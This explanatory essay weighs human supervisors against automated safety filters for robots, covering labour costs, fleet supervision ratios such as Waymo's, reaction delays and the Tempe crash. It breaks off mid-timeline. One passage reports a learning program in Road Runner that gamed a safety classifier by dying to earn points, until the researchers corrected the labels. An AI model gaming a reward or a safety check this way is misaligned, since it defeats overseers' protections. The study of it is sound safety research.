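# Human Supervisors and Automated Safety Filters for Robots: Labour Cost, Robustness and the Need for Accurate Models

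## The two safeguards and the argument between them

A robot that works near people can hurt them, and two kinds of safeguard can prevent this while it runs. A supervisor is a person who watches one or more robots, or responds when they request help, and can change what they do. A safety filter is a program between the robot's controller and its motors that passes safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. Supervisors earn wages and sometimes miss things. A filter runs continuously, but any proof that it prevents harm depends on a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and for many robots nobody has an accurate one. Anyone putting robots into a warehouse or a home has to choose between the two safeguards or combine them.

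### A cart, an aisle and a person

Suppose a warehouse cart is carrying boxes down an aisle to a packing station when a worker steps out from between two racks with her back to it. Either a supervisor or a filter must stop the cart.

The task policy is the software that gets the boxes delivered. Many times a second it proposes an action, which for a cart means a setting of the motors, brakes and steering. The proposal depends on the state, the list of quantities that matter for what happens next. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), treats the surroundings as part of the state, so the cart's state includes its speed and load and the worker's position and walking speed. A dynamics model is a rule that predicts the next state from the present state and action. For the cart alone, it might be a few lines of physics about wheels, weight and brakes. The model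 also needs a rule for the worker, which is harder to write because she may stop, step back or keep walking. Hsu and colleagues handle this uncertainty with an extra input, the disturbance, which covers whatever the rule leaves open, such as wind, worn motors and modelling error.

Designers also have to specify the failure set, which is the collection of states that count as harm, such as the cart touching the worker or a load spilled on the floor. The filter does not guard against anything they leave out. If they list contact with people but forget toppling boxes, a hard stop that throws a crate onto the worker's feet counts as a success. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) treats this as a general difficulty. Most filters assume that the designers already know the relevant hazards, and somebody must still translate a protection as broad as "don't hurt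 anyone" into physical limits that a program can check.

The unsafe set contains every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, whatever it does. A cart moving slowly towards a distant worker is outside this set because it can brake in time. If it approaches at speed, it eventually gets so close that even full braking won't stop it before it reaches her. If the racks also leave no room to swerve, the cart is then in the unsafe set, even though it hasn't hit her yet. The paper *Inevitable collision states* defined the idea formally for robots, with both fixed and moving obstacles. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the textbook case of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall, and adds that the region depends heavily on speed. A slow cart's unsafe set is barely larger than its failure set because the cart can stop almost where it is,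 while a fast cart's also covers a long stretch of aisle in front of the worker.

(The worker might jump clear, of course. Engineers who want a firm guarantee don't count on it: they call a state safe only if the robot can avoid harm for every movement the model allows her. Others settle for a high probability.)

The useful test is therefore whether the cart will still be able to avoid a collision after its next action. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching stopped traffic. Accelerating does not cause a crash immediately, but it can make one unavoidable a few moments later. A supervisor who waits until contact looks certain will act too late, as will a program that only checks whether the cart is touching anyone now.

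The fallback action is what the robot does when a safeguard refuses its proposed action. The cart brakes; a robot arm might retract. Hsu and colleagues describe an example similar to the warehouse. A mobile robot drives through an unmapped building, and the filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop by braking within space its sensors have already found to be free. They prove that this robot never hits anything if it starts from rest in free space. The proof assumes an exact estimate of the robot's position, a correct model of its motion, and surroundings in which nothing else moves. It doesn't cover the warehouse example because the worker in the aisle moves.

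### Three jobs for a supervisor

"Human supervision" can mean quite different jobs. The most direct is to watch one robot continuously. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, call this arrangement human-gated, meaning that the person decides when to take over and supplies the correct action. In the aisle, the supervisor notices the worker, judges that the cart isn't going to stop, and stops it. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) starts from the hypothesis that supervisors mentally simulate the robot's motion and step in when it seems about to leave the region they regard as safe. All of that takes time, so Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, rule out human intervention for tasks that are inherently fast.

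A supervisor can instead answer calls from many robots. Software on each robot estimates when it is in trouble and requests help, so nobody has to watch between calls. Wan and colleagues' term for this is robot-gated. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes the aim as sparing supervisors continuous monitoring. The employer gains a higher supervision ratio, meaning more robots per supervisor on duty, but the supervisor learns only of trouble that the software has flagged. If a cart's sensors miss the worker, it will not call about her. Even if they detect her, the cart has to send the call and the supervisor has to make sense of the screen and respond before the cart enters the unsafe set. Calls suit problems that can wait, such as an aisle blocked by a pallet.

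European machinery law describes a supervisor of roughly this kind. For autonomous mobile machines, the European Union (2026) defines the supervisory function as remote, non-permanent surveillance, and it allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine's own control system must carry out the safety functions, so a supervisor cannot replace a cart's ability to stop by itself. However, a cart that requires the supervisory function may not run while that function is off.

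Some workplaces combine watching robots with responding to calls for help. *HELP* (2026) describes a set-up in which two people look after twelve robots. One walks the floor and flags robots that need help, and the other takes over those robots by remote control.

The supervisor's remaining job is to label dangerous actions so that a program can learn to recognise them. Saunders and colleagues had a person sit between a learning program and an Atari video game, block each action that would have led to a catastrophe, and substitute a safe one. The software recorded every situation, the proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and replaced the person once it did well enough on held-out examples. In a warehouse, supervisors would spend some weeks stopping carts, and the recordings would train a classifier to replace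 them. The employer would pay for most of the labour at the start instead of on every shift, at least until the carts or aisles changed so much that the old labels no longer fit and a person had to label new examples.

The labelling produces a safety filter, so the two safeguards are less distinct than their names suggest. Wan and colleagues find the same pattern across their survey. Human verdicts are so expensive that researchers use them to train cheaper automated checkers.

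### What makes a program a safety filter

Bajcsy and Fisac divide a filter into three parts: a fallback policy, which picks the fallback action; a safety monitor, which checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action; and an intervention scheme, which allows the action if the check passes and substitutes another if it doesn't. In the aisle, the task policy proposes to keep rolling. The monitor computes whether the brakes could still stop the cart short of the worker one step later. If they could, the cart rolls on; if not, it brakes now. Braking now will work because the check one step earlier established that it would. Some filters switch entirely to the fallback, while others look for the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the robot safe, so the cart might slow down without stopping.

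The filter uses no information about boxes or packing stations, so the same filter can guard a new task policy, including a learned neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as the cart and its surroundings stay the same.

Filters and supervisors can make the same two kinds of error. They can miss a hazard, letting a dangerous action through, or raise a false alarm, stopping a safe action or calling for help needlessly. A safeguard's conservatism is the amount of safe and useful behaviour it forbids. It is easy to make a safeguard too conservative, because keeping a cart at its charging dock prevents it from hitting anyone. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the next exit instead.

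An emergency stop halts the machine when somebody presses the red button or a fault trips it. Unlike a filter, it doesn't examine the cart's next action, so it is only as good as whoever or whatever triggers it. The European Union accepts emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards but not as a replacement for them. Halting is also not always safe. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that a two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power. It needs a controller to bring it to a steady stance instead, and from some states even that controller fails.

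A monitor that only detects trouble isn't a filter either, because a correct alarm doesn't stop the cart unless someone acts on it. For this reason, Bajcsy and Fisac argue that detection needs a response tied to it. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter checks every command and changes the unsafe ones even when no alarm has gone off. The same software can be a monitor or work much like a filter, depending on what engineers connect it to. Sun and colleagues train a neural network to estimate whether a humanoid could still stop safely from its present state. The network is a diagnostic tool if its estimate only appears on a screen, but if engineers connect it to the fallback controller, it stops the robot while a safe stop is still possible, which is most of what a filter does.

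Engineers can act earlier, during training, by penalising a learning controller whenever it does something harmful, in the hope that it will do so less often. But when the cart meets the worker, nothing checks the controller's commands before they reach the motors, so the cart will keep rolling if training left the controller with some tendency to do so. Saunders and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a controller learning purely by trial and error has to try a harmful action, or something close to it, before it can learn from the penalty.

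### The argument

Wan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which human judgement is costly to collect at scale, but an explicit rule holds only where its state estimates and physical assumptions match reality. The following steps set out the argument, each with what would make it false.

1. Supervision costs labour, and the labour grows with the fleet. This is false if one supervisor can take on more and more robots without letting more hazards through.
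2. People fail in known ways, such as lapses of attention and slow reactions. This is false if supervisors on ordinary shifts catch practically every hazard in time.
3. A filter saves that labour, but its guarantee depends on a dynamics model. This is false if a filter can carry a guarantee without any such model, or if filters halt robots so often that just as many people have to come and restart them.
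4. Complex robots often lack an accurate model. This is false if engineers can routinely produce, for such robots, a model with a proven limit on its error that is tight enough to use.
5. So a deployer must pay for people, accept a filter without a guarantee, or narrow the robot's job. This is false if one of the steps above is, or if there is some further way out, such as a cart so light and soft that contact does no harm.

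Hsu and colleagues insist that a safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a robot will avoid a particular class of failure, and doesn't promise absolute safety. A filter without a guarantee may still stop the cart nearly every time. A human supervisor has no guarantee either. If the 2018 hypothesis about mental simulation is right, the supervisor also relies on a model, one that nobody has written down and whose errors nobody can bound. To compare the two safeguards fairly, a deployer therefore needs to know how many hazards each one misses in the same aisle, and a proof about one of them doesn't establish that.

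The argument also omits that even a perfect model doesn't guarantee a perfect filter. As Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, a filter that intervenes only when strictly necessary is too hard to compute for most robots of practical interest. Engineers therefore settle for filters that forbid more than they need to, which means the cart stops for workers who were never in danger.

The most direct challenge to the claim that filters need accurate models comes from filters that do without a hand-written model. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) consider robots whose dynamics are complex or unavailable, and train a filter to learn from experience which actions to block. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) also assumes no known model, and learns one from recorded robot data. Methods like these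 would refute the claim if they could provide a safety guarantee that holds on a real robot. Good performance alone would make filters without guarantees more attractive, but would not refute it.

A deployer can also use different approaches in different parts of the building. Narrowing the robot's job can be as simple as putting up a fence. The European Union lets autonomous mobile machines work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge, with devices that detect people and obstacles, or with both where the risk requires it. If the aisle is closed off, the model's state no longer has to include the worker, and the model mostly has to get the cart's own braking right.

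## What human supervision costs in labour

Nobody has to watch robots in a fenced-off aisle, but most deployers want their robots to work among people. There the first premise of the argument applies: supervision takes labour, and the labour grows with the fleet. The premise conflates two kinds of labour that behave differently. During training, somebody has to stop the robot's worst mistakes and teach software to recognise them. In service, somebody has to respond each time a robot gets stuck, for as long as the robots run.

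### Labelling danger during training

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues calculated how much human labour training would require under a scheme in which a person blocks a learning program's dangerous actions until a classifier, the Blocker, can take over. Their experiments used Atari games and are now dated, but the calculation still applies because it depends only on how often danger occurs and how fast a person can judge it.

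Two of the researchers did the watching themselves, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. Nothing in an Atari game hurts anybody, so they had to declare some outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. They picked dangers that a correction at the last moment could still avert, which meant that the person watching needed no skill at the game. (A fast cart is less forgiving. By the last moment it is already in the unsafe set.)

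The human time comes to

C = t × ρ × N

where C is the total time a person spends watching and t is the average time it takes to judge one observation, meaning a frame of the game together with the action the program proposes. The ratio ρ is the number of observations that go by for each catastrophe the program attempts. N is the number of attempted catastrophes the classifier has to see before it can recognise them reliably.

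In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which works out to about 20,000 frames and a little under four and a half hours of watching. The time was this short because the program was a beginner and steered towards the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen once every 166 frames, so examples accumulated quickly. Once it had learned to stay out, ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a program that already avoided the zone, and had still wanted a Blocker in case it slipped, the labour would have been 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds. That is about 110 days of round-the-clock watching, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

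Faster judging would still leave a lot of labour. Saunders and colleagues put the minimum for t, the time per judgement, at a tenth of a second, which would cut the 110 days to two weeks of continuous work. They also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. A learning program of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, and they estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch it do so.

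For a robot in a building, it is easier to multiply t and ρ first, which gives the average time a person watches between one dangerous action and the next. If a cart proposes something dangerous once an hour, collecting 120 examples takes 120 hours. If it does so once every hundred hours, collecting them takes 12,000 hours, or between six and seven years of one person's full-time work. Ten people could finish sooner, but the total wages would be the same. The 120 examples were enough for a danger zone that is a fixed strip of screen. A worker who may step out of any gap, in any clothing and any light, presumably requires many more.

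So the better the task policy already is, the more human labour it takes to train a classifier to guard it in this way. One way to reduce that labour is to seek out danger deliberately. Saunders and colleagues suggest using learners that explore aggressively at first, or that have practised seeking out catastrophes in simulation, because either would lower ρ. A warehouse could do something similar by pushing dummies into a cart's path, though the classifier might learn to recognise dummies better than people. They also suggest calling the person only when the robot nears a situation it hasn't met before. But then the software that decides when to call the person must never overlook a new kind of danger, and the classifier needed the labels to learn to spot danger in the first place.

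### What the hours bought

Without oversight, the programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of the three games. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a player can die in more varied ways, the rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001. At the lower rate, a run of 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths.

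An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier did much worse. The program could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level, so training rewarded deaths that the Blocker failed to recognise. After about 16 million frames, the program learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. The death rate climbed almost to that of a program with no oversight. The researchers then spent twenty minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. With the retrained classifier, the death rate was a twentieth of what it had been. Those twenty minutes of checking were probably worth more than several extra hours of watching, but a budget that covers only watching would leave them out.

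The labels were also reusable, at least in the simplest game. The Pong Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to programs with other designs and learning methods, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A company with a hundred identical carts in similar aisles might therefore pay for the labelling only once. The labelling cost is an exception to the premise because it grows with the variety of hazards and places but hardly at all with the number of robots.

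The company can't switch the classifier off when the robot seems to have learned its lesson. Saunders and colleagues compared the Blocker with a program that received heavy penalties for catastrophes but was free to cause them. That program never stopped causing them completely. To see why, they measured how often a program that had mastered Pong behind the Blocker still tried to enter the forbidden zone. It made about one attempt per hundred episodes. Its probability of choosing the forbidden move kept drifting, ranging from one in a billion to 0.3, because it no longer encountered the danger and kept forgetting to avoid it. When the researchers froze its learning and made it always choose its top-rated action, the attempts ceased. A robot that goes on learning in service therefore needs a permanent guard, whether that is a program or a paid worker.

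### Robots that are stuck rather than dangerous

In more recent work on physical robots, the person has a different role. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks: picking an eggplant out of a group of objects, inserting a flexible tube, seating a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. A person could take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. Under an established method called HiL-SERL, in which the arm learns from its own attempts and from these corrections, the person was in control for 34.3% of the steps the arm took during training, and for half of the steps in the towel task.

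Deng and colleagues argue that most of human supervisors' effort goes into attempts that are safe but make no progress. For example, a memory module catches on the edge of its slot, and the arm keeps nudging it until the person steps in. A monitor that detects danger would not flag this.

Their remedy is to detect the lack of progress. A neural network estimates a value V, which runs from 0 at the start of the job to 1 when it is done. At each step the software compares the latest gain in V with the gain expected from a healthy attempt, and adds up the shortfalls over a recent window, giving older ones less weight. It then multiplies the total by 1 − V, the share of the job remaining. If, for illustration, the expected gain is 0.02 per step, one step without progress adds a shortfall of 0.02. The software should ignore a shortfall that small, because an arm often loses a little progress while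 it adjusts its grip. Ten such steps add up to 0.2, ignoring the lower weight on older steps. Early on, at V = 0.3, that gives a score of 0.14. At V = 0.9 it gives only 0.02, so the software takes longer to interrupt an arm that has nearly finished.

When the score crosses a threshold, the software searches a memory of past rescues for the most similar scene. A second controller then steers the arm towards the good position it reached afterwards in that earlier case. Since the memory consists of episodes in which the arm needed rescuing, some of the labour saved depends on labour already done, much as with the Blocker.

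With this addition, the person's share of the steps fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the arm's success rate in its final trials rose from 81% to 88%. The drop in human control is large and appeared on all five jobs. The gain in success is uncertain, because each job had only twenty final trials, so a single trial changes a job's success rate by five points.

Deng and colleagues also ran a method that predicts outright failures and recovers from them, and it reduced the person's share only to 24.6%. If impending failures had caused most of the takeovers, predicting them should have saved most of the labour. This comparison is decent indirect evidence for the claim about where the time goes, but it comes from one robot arm in one laboratory.

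Deng and colleagues counted the steps during which the person controlled the arm, but someone who may have to take over at any moment must also watch the other steps. Cutting the steps under human control by more than half might therefore save no wages unless the person can safely do something else in between.

The finding also matters for the choice between supervisors and filters, because a safety filter checks only for danger and would save none of the labour spent on a jammed memory module. If most human time goes to such faults, even a perfect filter would leave most of the labour to people.

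### How many robots one person can serve

The person can turn to something else if the robot calls when it needs help, and the something else can be another robot. Research on human-robot interaction has two terms for working out how far this goes. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it going again. While one robot runs unattended, its supervisor can deal with others in turn, and the number that fit is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first robot back gives the fan-out, the largest number of robots that one person can serve:

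fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each cart in a warehouse calls once every 20 minutes and each call takes 30 seconds. Between calls the cart runs alone for 19.5 minutes, which is 39 times as long as the call, so the fan-out is 40.

Assigning 40 carts to one supervisor would cause long waits, because the fan-out assumes that each cart calls just as the supervisor finishes with the one before. Real calls bunch up, and carts that call while the supervisor is busy stand still until they get attention. Queueing theory gives the mean wait if calls arrive at random and independently and their lengths vary widely around the 30-second average. For a single supervisor who is busy for a fraction u of the time, it is the average call length multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u). With 20 carts, u is 0.5 and the mean wait is 30 seconds. With 36 carts, u is 0.9 and the mean wait is four and a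 half minutes. With 40, u is 1 and the formula has no finite answer, so the queue grows until so many carts are standing still that new calls become less frequent.

Larger teams fare much better, even with the same number of carts per person.

| Carts | Supervisors | Carts per supervisor | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 36 | 1 | 36 | 4.5 minutes |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 0.2 seconds |
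| 360 | 10 | 36 | 20 seconds |

When one supervisor looks after 20 carts, half of the calls come while that person is busy. When ten supervisors share 200 carts, a call waits only if all ten are busy, which happens to about one call in 28. The last row shows that ten people can look after 36 carts each and still answer sooner than one person who has 20.

Labour grows with the fleet, but a big operator needs fewer supervisors per robot than a small one for the same quality of service. A company with 20 carts in each of ten buildings can put one supervisor in each building and accept half-minute waits. If the same ten people cover all the buildings from one room, the waits practically vanish. Alternatively, the company can keep the half-minute waits and employ fewer people. The saving requires that any supervisor can take any call. Special qualifications split the supervisors into smaller groups.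 The robotaxi company Waymo, for instance, matches each request to somebody certified for that kind of request.

### When every robot calls at once

The table also depends on calls being independent. Sometimes a wireless network drops out, or somebody moves the racks overnight, and every cart meets the same problem within a minute. If 200 carts call ten supervisors at once and each call takes 30 seconds, the supervisors need ten minutes to answer them all, and the average cart waits almost five. The figures are the same for 20 carts and one supervisor. Sharing supervisors among more carts doesn't shorten the wait, because it only helps when some supervisors are idle, and here they are all busy.

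This happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for human confirmation before crossing. Waymo later said that so many requests arrived in a short time that a backlog formed, and that the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company has roughly 43 vehicles for every supervisor on duty. If every car sent a request at once and each took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait over 20 minutes.

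An operator can prepare for this by paying for people who mostly sit idle, or by making sure that a robot that gets no answer does no harm. Driverless-vehicle companies rely heavily on the second approach. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the American senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless lorries must stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, which runs robotaxis and was one of several companies Markey sent the same questions, replied that it tracks how busy its supervisors are and, when they are too busy, will bring in more of them, move calls to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A shortage of supervisors can therefore limit how many robotaxis run.

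A fallback action that is safe for one robot can still be a nuisance when many robots take it at once. One car stopped at a junction inconveniences the drivers behind it, but dozens of stopped cars can block the streets.

### Waymo: 70 people and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), and the vehicles gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The supervision ratio was therefore about 43 vehicles per person on duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of labour a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The cars cover about ten miles per ride, including empty miles. A human driver averaging 20 miles an hour would take half an hour to drive that distance, so on this measure Waymo has removed well over nine-tenths of the driver's time.

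The 1.8 minutes include time spent waiting for calls, so answering them must take less than that. Waymo keeps the number of calls confidential. If each call took 30 seconds, there would be time for at most three and a half calls per ride.

These people supervise the cars only in a limited sense. They don't watch the cars, and a car can reject their suggestions. Their work ranges from checking whether a seat is clean to proposing a path around an obstacle. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the onboard software is responsible for avoiding collisions in real time, and that the calls aren't meant for this. It also wrote that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves its question before anyone answers. So here too, the people on duty mostly deal with robots that are unsure or stuck. Waymo's ratio of 43 to one is evidence about the labour cost of keeping cars moving, not about how many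 robots one person could keep from hurting anybody.

This ratio also counts seats rather than employees. Tesla told Markey that its supervisors spend seven and a half hours of each shift in the seat. Five such shifts make 37.5 hours, and a week has 168, so keeping one seat filled round the clock takes about four and a half people, not counting sick leave or holidays. Aurora's people work three or four twelve-hour shifts a week, which lowers the number to about four, ignoring breaks. At those rates, Waymo's 70 seats need about 300 people, and the ratio falls to about ten cars per supervisor employed. Breaks can raise the number of people needed further. At May Mobility, a smaller driverless-vehicle company, supervisors rest for ten minutes after every 75 minutes of work.

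Where these people work also affects the wage bill. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and the rest are in the United States, including an entire senior team that deals with collisions and the police.

The figure of 70 also excludes most of the people who keep the service running. In its letter, Waymo mentions mechanics, electricians, cleaners and others who prepare the cars for passengers, security guards, depot managers, and professional drivers who test the technology, and describes the remote staff as a relatively small part of the total. Some of the omitted work is also supervision, since somebody may have to drive out to the car when a call can't solve the problem. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it may send field staff in such cases.

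Motional also gave rare figures on how the calls change as the software improves. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the cars got better at changing lanes and steering around things, that share fell to about 6%. The figures don't show how many calls there were in either year. They do suggest that a company can almost eliminate a common type of call once it has identified it, and that supervisors then spend their time on the remaining types. Motional uses the plans its people have reviewed to train the cars, so supervision in service produces labels, as supervision in training does.

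### Delivery robots in Seoul and the United States

One person might be expected to supervise many pavement robots, because they are slower than cars and less of a hazard when stopped. The food delivery company Baemin has gone from two or three robots per supervisor to more than 20 since it started its Seoul service in February 2025, as reported in The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026). The company credits a change in its monitoring system. Supervisors used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. Over the same period, interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their earlier level. Eight times two or three is 16 to 24, so fewer interventions alone could explain the new ratio, if each takes as long as before and each robot makes about as many deliveries per hour.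 The published figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The fleet has a little over 20 robots, so the ratio means that one person can cover all of them. Even so, it may overstate the supervisor's workload. The robots travel a combined total of a little over 7,000 kilometres a month and operate 14 hours a day. At a walking pace of five kilometres an hour, only three or four would be moving at any one time on average. At three kilometres an hour, which allows for waits at crossings, five or six would be. Mealtimes must be busier, but overseeing 20 robots is much easier when most of them are parked.

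The supervision ratio is a poor guide to labour per unit of work, as a comparison of Baemin with Waymo shows. If one person is on duty in Seoul throughout the 14 hours, Baemin uses about three and a half minutes of supervision per kilometre, while Waymo uses between six and seven seconds. Their ratios differ by a factor of two, but their labour per kilometre differs by a factor of more than thirty, mainly because cars are fast and busy. This doesn't make Baemin inefficient, since a kilometre of pavement may well be harder to automate than a kilometre of road, and a delivery differs in value from a taxi ride. To estimate what supervision will cost, a deployer should still divide supervision labour by deliveries or rides rather than rely on the number of robots per person.

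Baemin's headline figure is that its robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, which leaves about 56 kilometres a month with it. That happens to be the distance the entire service drove on its own in a month when it started. The share of distance that needs human help has fallen sharply, but the number of kilometres may not have changed much.

Serve Robotics has a far larger fleet of more than 2,000 delivery robots in American cities. Its supervisors watch deliveries remotely and step in when a robot meets a difficult obstacle or a safety problem. In December 2026 the company introduced a new navigation model. According to Boursorama's *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, the model cut human interventions by a third and raised the robots' speed in crowded places by more than half.

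A one-third drop in interventions may or may not let one person supervise more robots, depending on whether the company measured it per hour or per kilometre. If each robot needs a third fewer interventions per hour, each supervisor can take on 50% more robots. If the drop is per kilometre and each robot also travels 50% farther per hour, the number of interventions per hour stays the same, because two-thirds times one and a half is one. The company still benefits because the robots make 50% more deliveries, but each supervisor looks after the same number of robots as before.

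Serve has not published a figure for the wages involved. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, told investors in November that better autonomy was reducing the cost of staff who support the robots (NewsBreak, *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The savings he quantified came to about $1 million in the quarter, and the two examples were cheaper repairs and a simpler way of getting the robots onto the streets each day. Serve's operating loss that quarter was $59.2 million, on revenue of $2.8 million. The supervision ratio does not include the people who still have to repair the robots and set them out every day.

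## How reliably a human supervisor prevents harm

Paying supervisors improves safety only if they step in when they should. The argument's second premise is that inattention and slow reactions can prevent them from doing so.

### From hazard to brake

To stop a cart from hitting somebody, a supervisor has to notice the hazard, understand it, decide to step in and press the right control, and the command then has to reach the cart. A supervisor looking at another screen won't notice a worker in the aisle, and one who looks up late may not be able to tell whether the cart is already slowing down. A supervisor who understands the danger may still wait to see whether the cart will avoid the collision on its own, or fumble with a control that has gone unused for months. A wireless link can also lose the command. If each of these five steps succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the others,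 about one intervention in twenty would still fail.

Even a faultless intervention takes time, and the robot keeps moving:

stopping distance = v × (reaction time + delay) + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the robot's speed, a is its deceleration when braking, and the delay is the time that signals spend in transit. Suppose a remote supervisor reacts in 1.5 seconds, and the pictures from the robot and the command back to it take a total of 0.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the robot travels 18 metres before it starts to brake, then another 10 metres while braking at 5 m/s². With an automatic onboard brake that reacts in 0.1 seconds, it would travel only 1 metre before starting to brake.

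| Speed | Covered before braking, remote supervisor | Covered before braking, automatic brake | Covered while braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (brisk walk) | 2.7 m | 0.15 m | 0.2 m |
| 5 m/s | 9 m | 0.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 18 m | 1 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 36 m | 2 m | 40 m |

Slow robots have the same problem. A cart moving at walking pace can stop within about 20 centimetres once it brakes, but it travels 2.7 metres while the supervisor reacts. If the worker steps out two metres ahead of it, the supervisor can't stop the cart before it reaches her.

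A delay of 0.3 seconds is realistic. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers the senator's questioning of seven driverless-vehicle companies. The average one-way delays reported to him ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo gave 150 milliseconds for its staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Most of these companies' remote staff only advise the car and cannot brake it, but Tesla's can drive one remotely at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels eight metres in 1.8 seconds.

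Markey's office treats the delays as a serious danger and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. For sudden hazards, though, the supervisor's reaction time matters far more. If a supervisor abroad had to brake a car travelling at 10 metres per second, the car would cover 15 metres while the supervisor reacted. Moving the job to the United States would shorten the stopping distance by about two metres, counting the signal delay in both directions.

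A reaction time of 1.5 seconds also assumes that the supervisor is paying attention. In an experiment reported by Newcastle University (2024), remote drivers monitoring a self-driving vehicle took an average of 5.3 seconds longer to react when distracted by a reading task, and 4.2 seconds longer to decide what to do. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would travel an extra 53 metres from the slower reaction alone.

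### Long watches and reliable machines

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, draws on laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to monitor the display for the supervisor. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people stop checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since they can copy down numbers without taking them in.

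Bainbridge thought taking control was as hard as noticing the need for it. Manual skill fades without practice. Plant operators who ran a process by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, and someone who takes over suddenly hasn't had this preparation. Takeovers also tend to happen when something unusual is wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Better automation therefore gives people less practice for the rare occasions when it fails, and Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

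Attention may decline in less than half an hour. In the experiments in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, people did a driving-like tracking task while watching for targets, and their performance declined within sessions of about 12 minutes. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 people supervise a simulated aircraft autopilot for about 90 minutes. After gaps of 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps for three seconds, and participants had to judge whether the change followed a rule. They reacted more slowly after longer gaps and did not respond in about 10% of trials.

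That miss rate doesn't carry over to robots, because the researchers made the changes hard to spot and the rule awkward to apply. The effect of waiting is more worrying, because it appeared with gaps of at most a minute and a half, and the supervisor of a good robot may wait days between real hazards.

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Air traffic controllers are among the most studied workers in monitoring jobs, but the review *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* found that most studies used simulators and only four collected data in real or realistic shifts. Nobody had tested a model for predicting lapses on live operations. The evidence that attention declines is strong, but a deployer can't use it to estimate how many hazards a supervisor will miss in a month.

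### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a supervisor sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

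| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The supervisor looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
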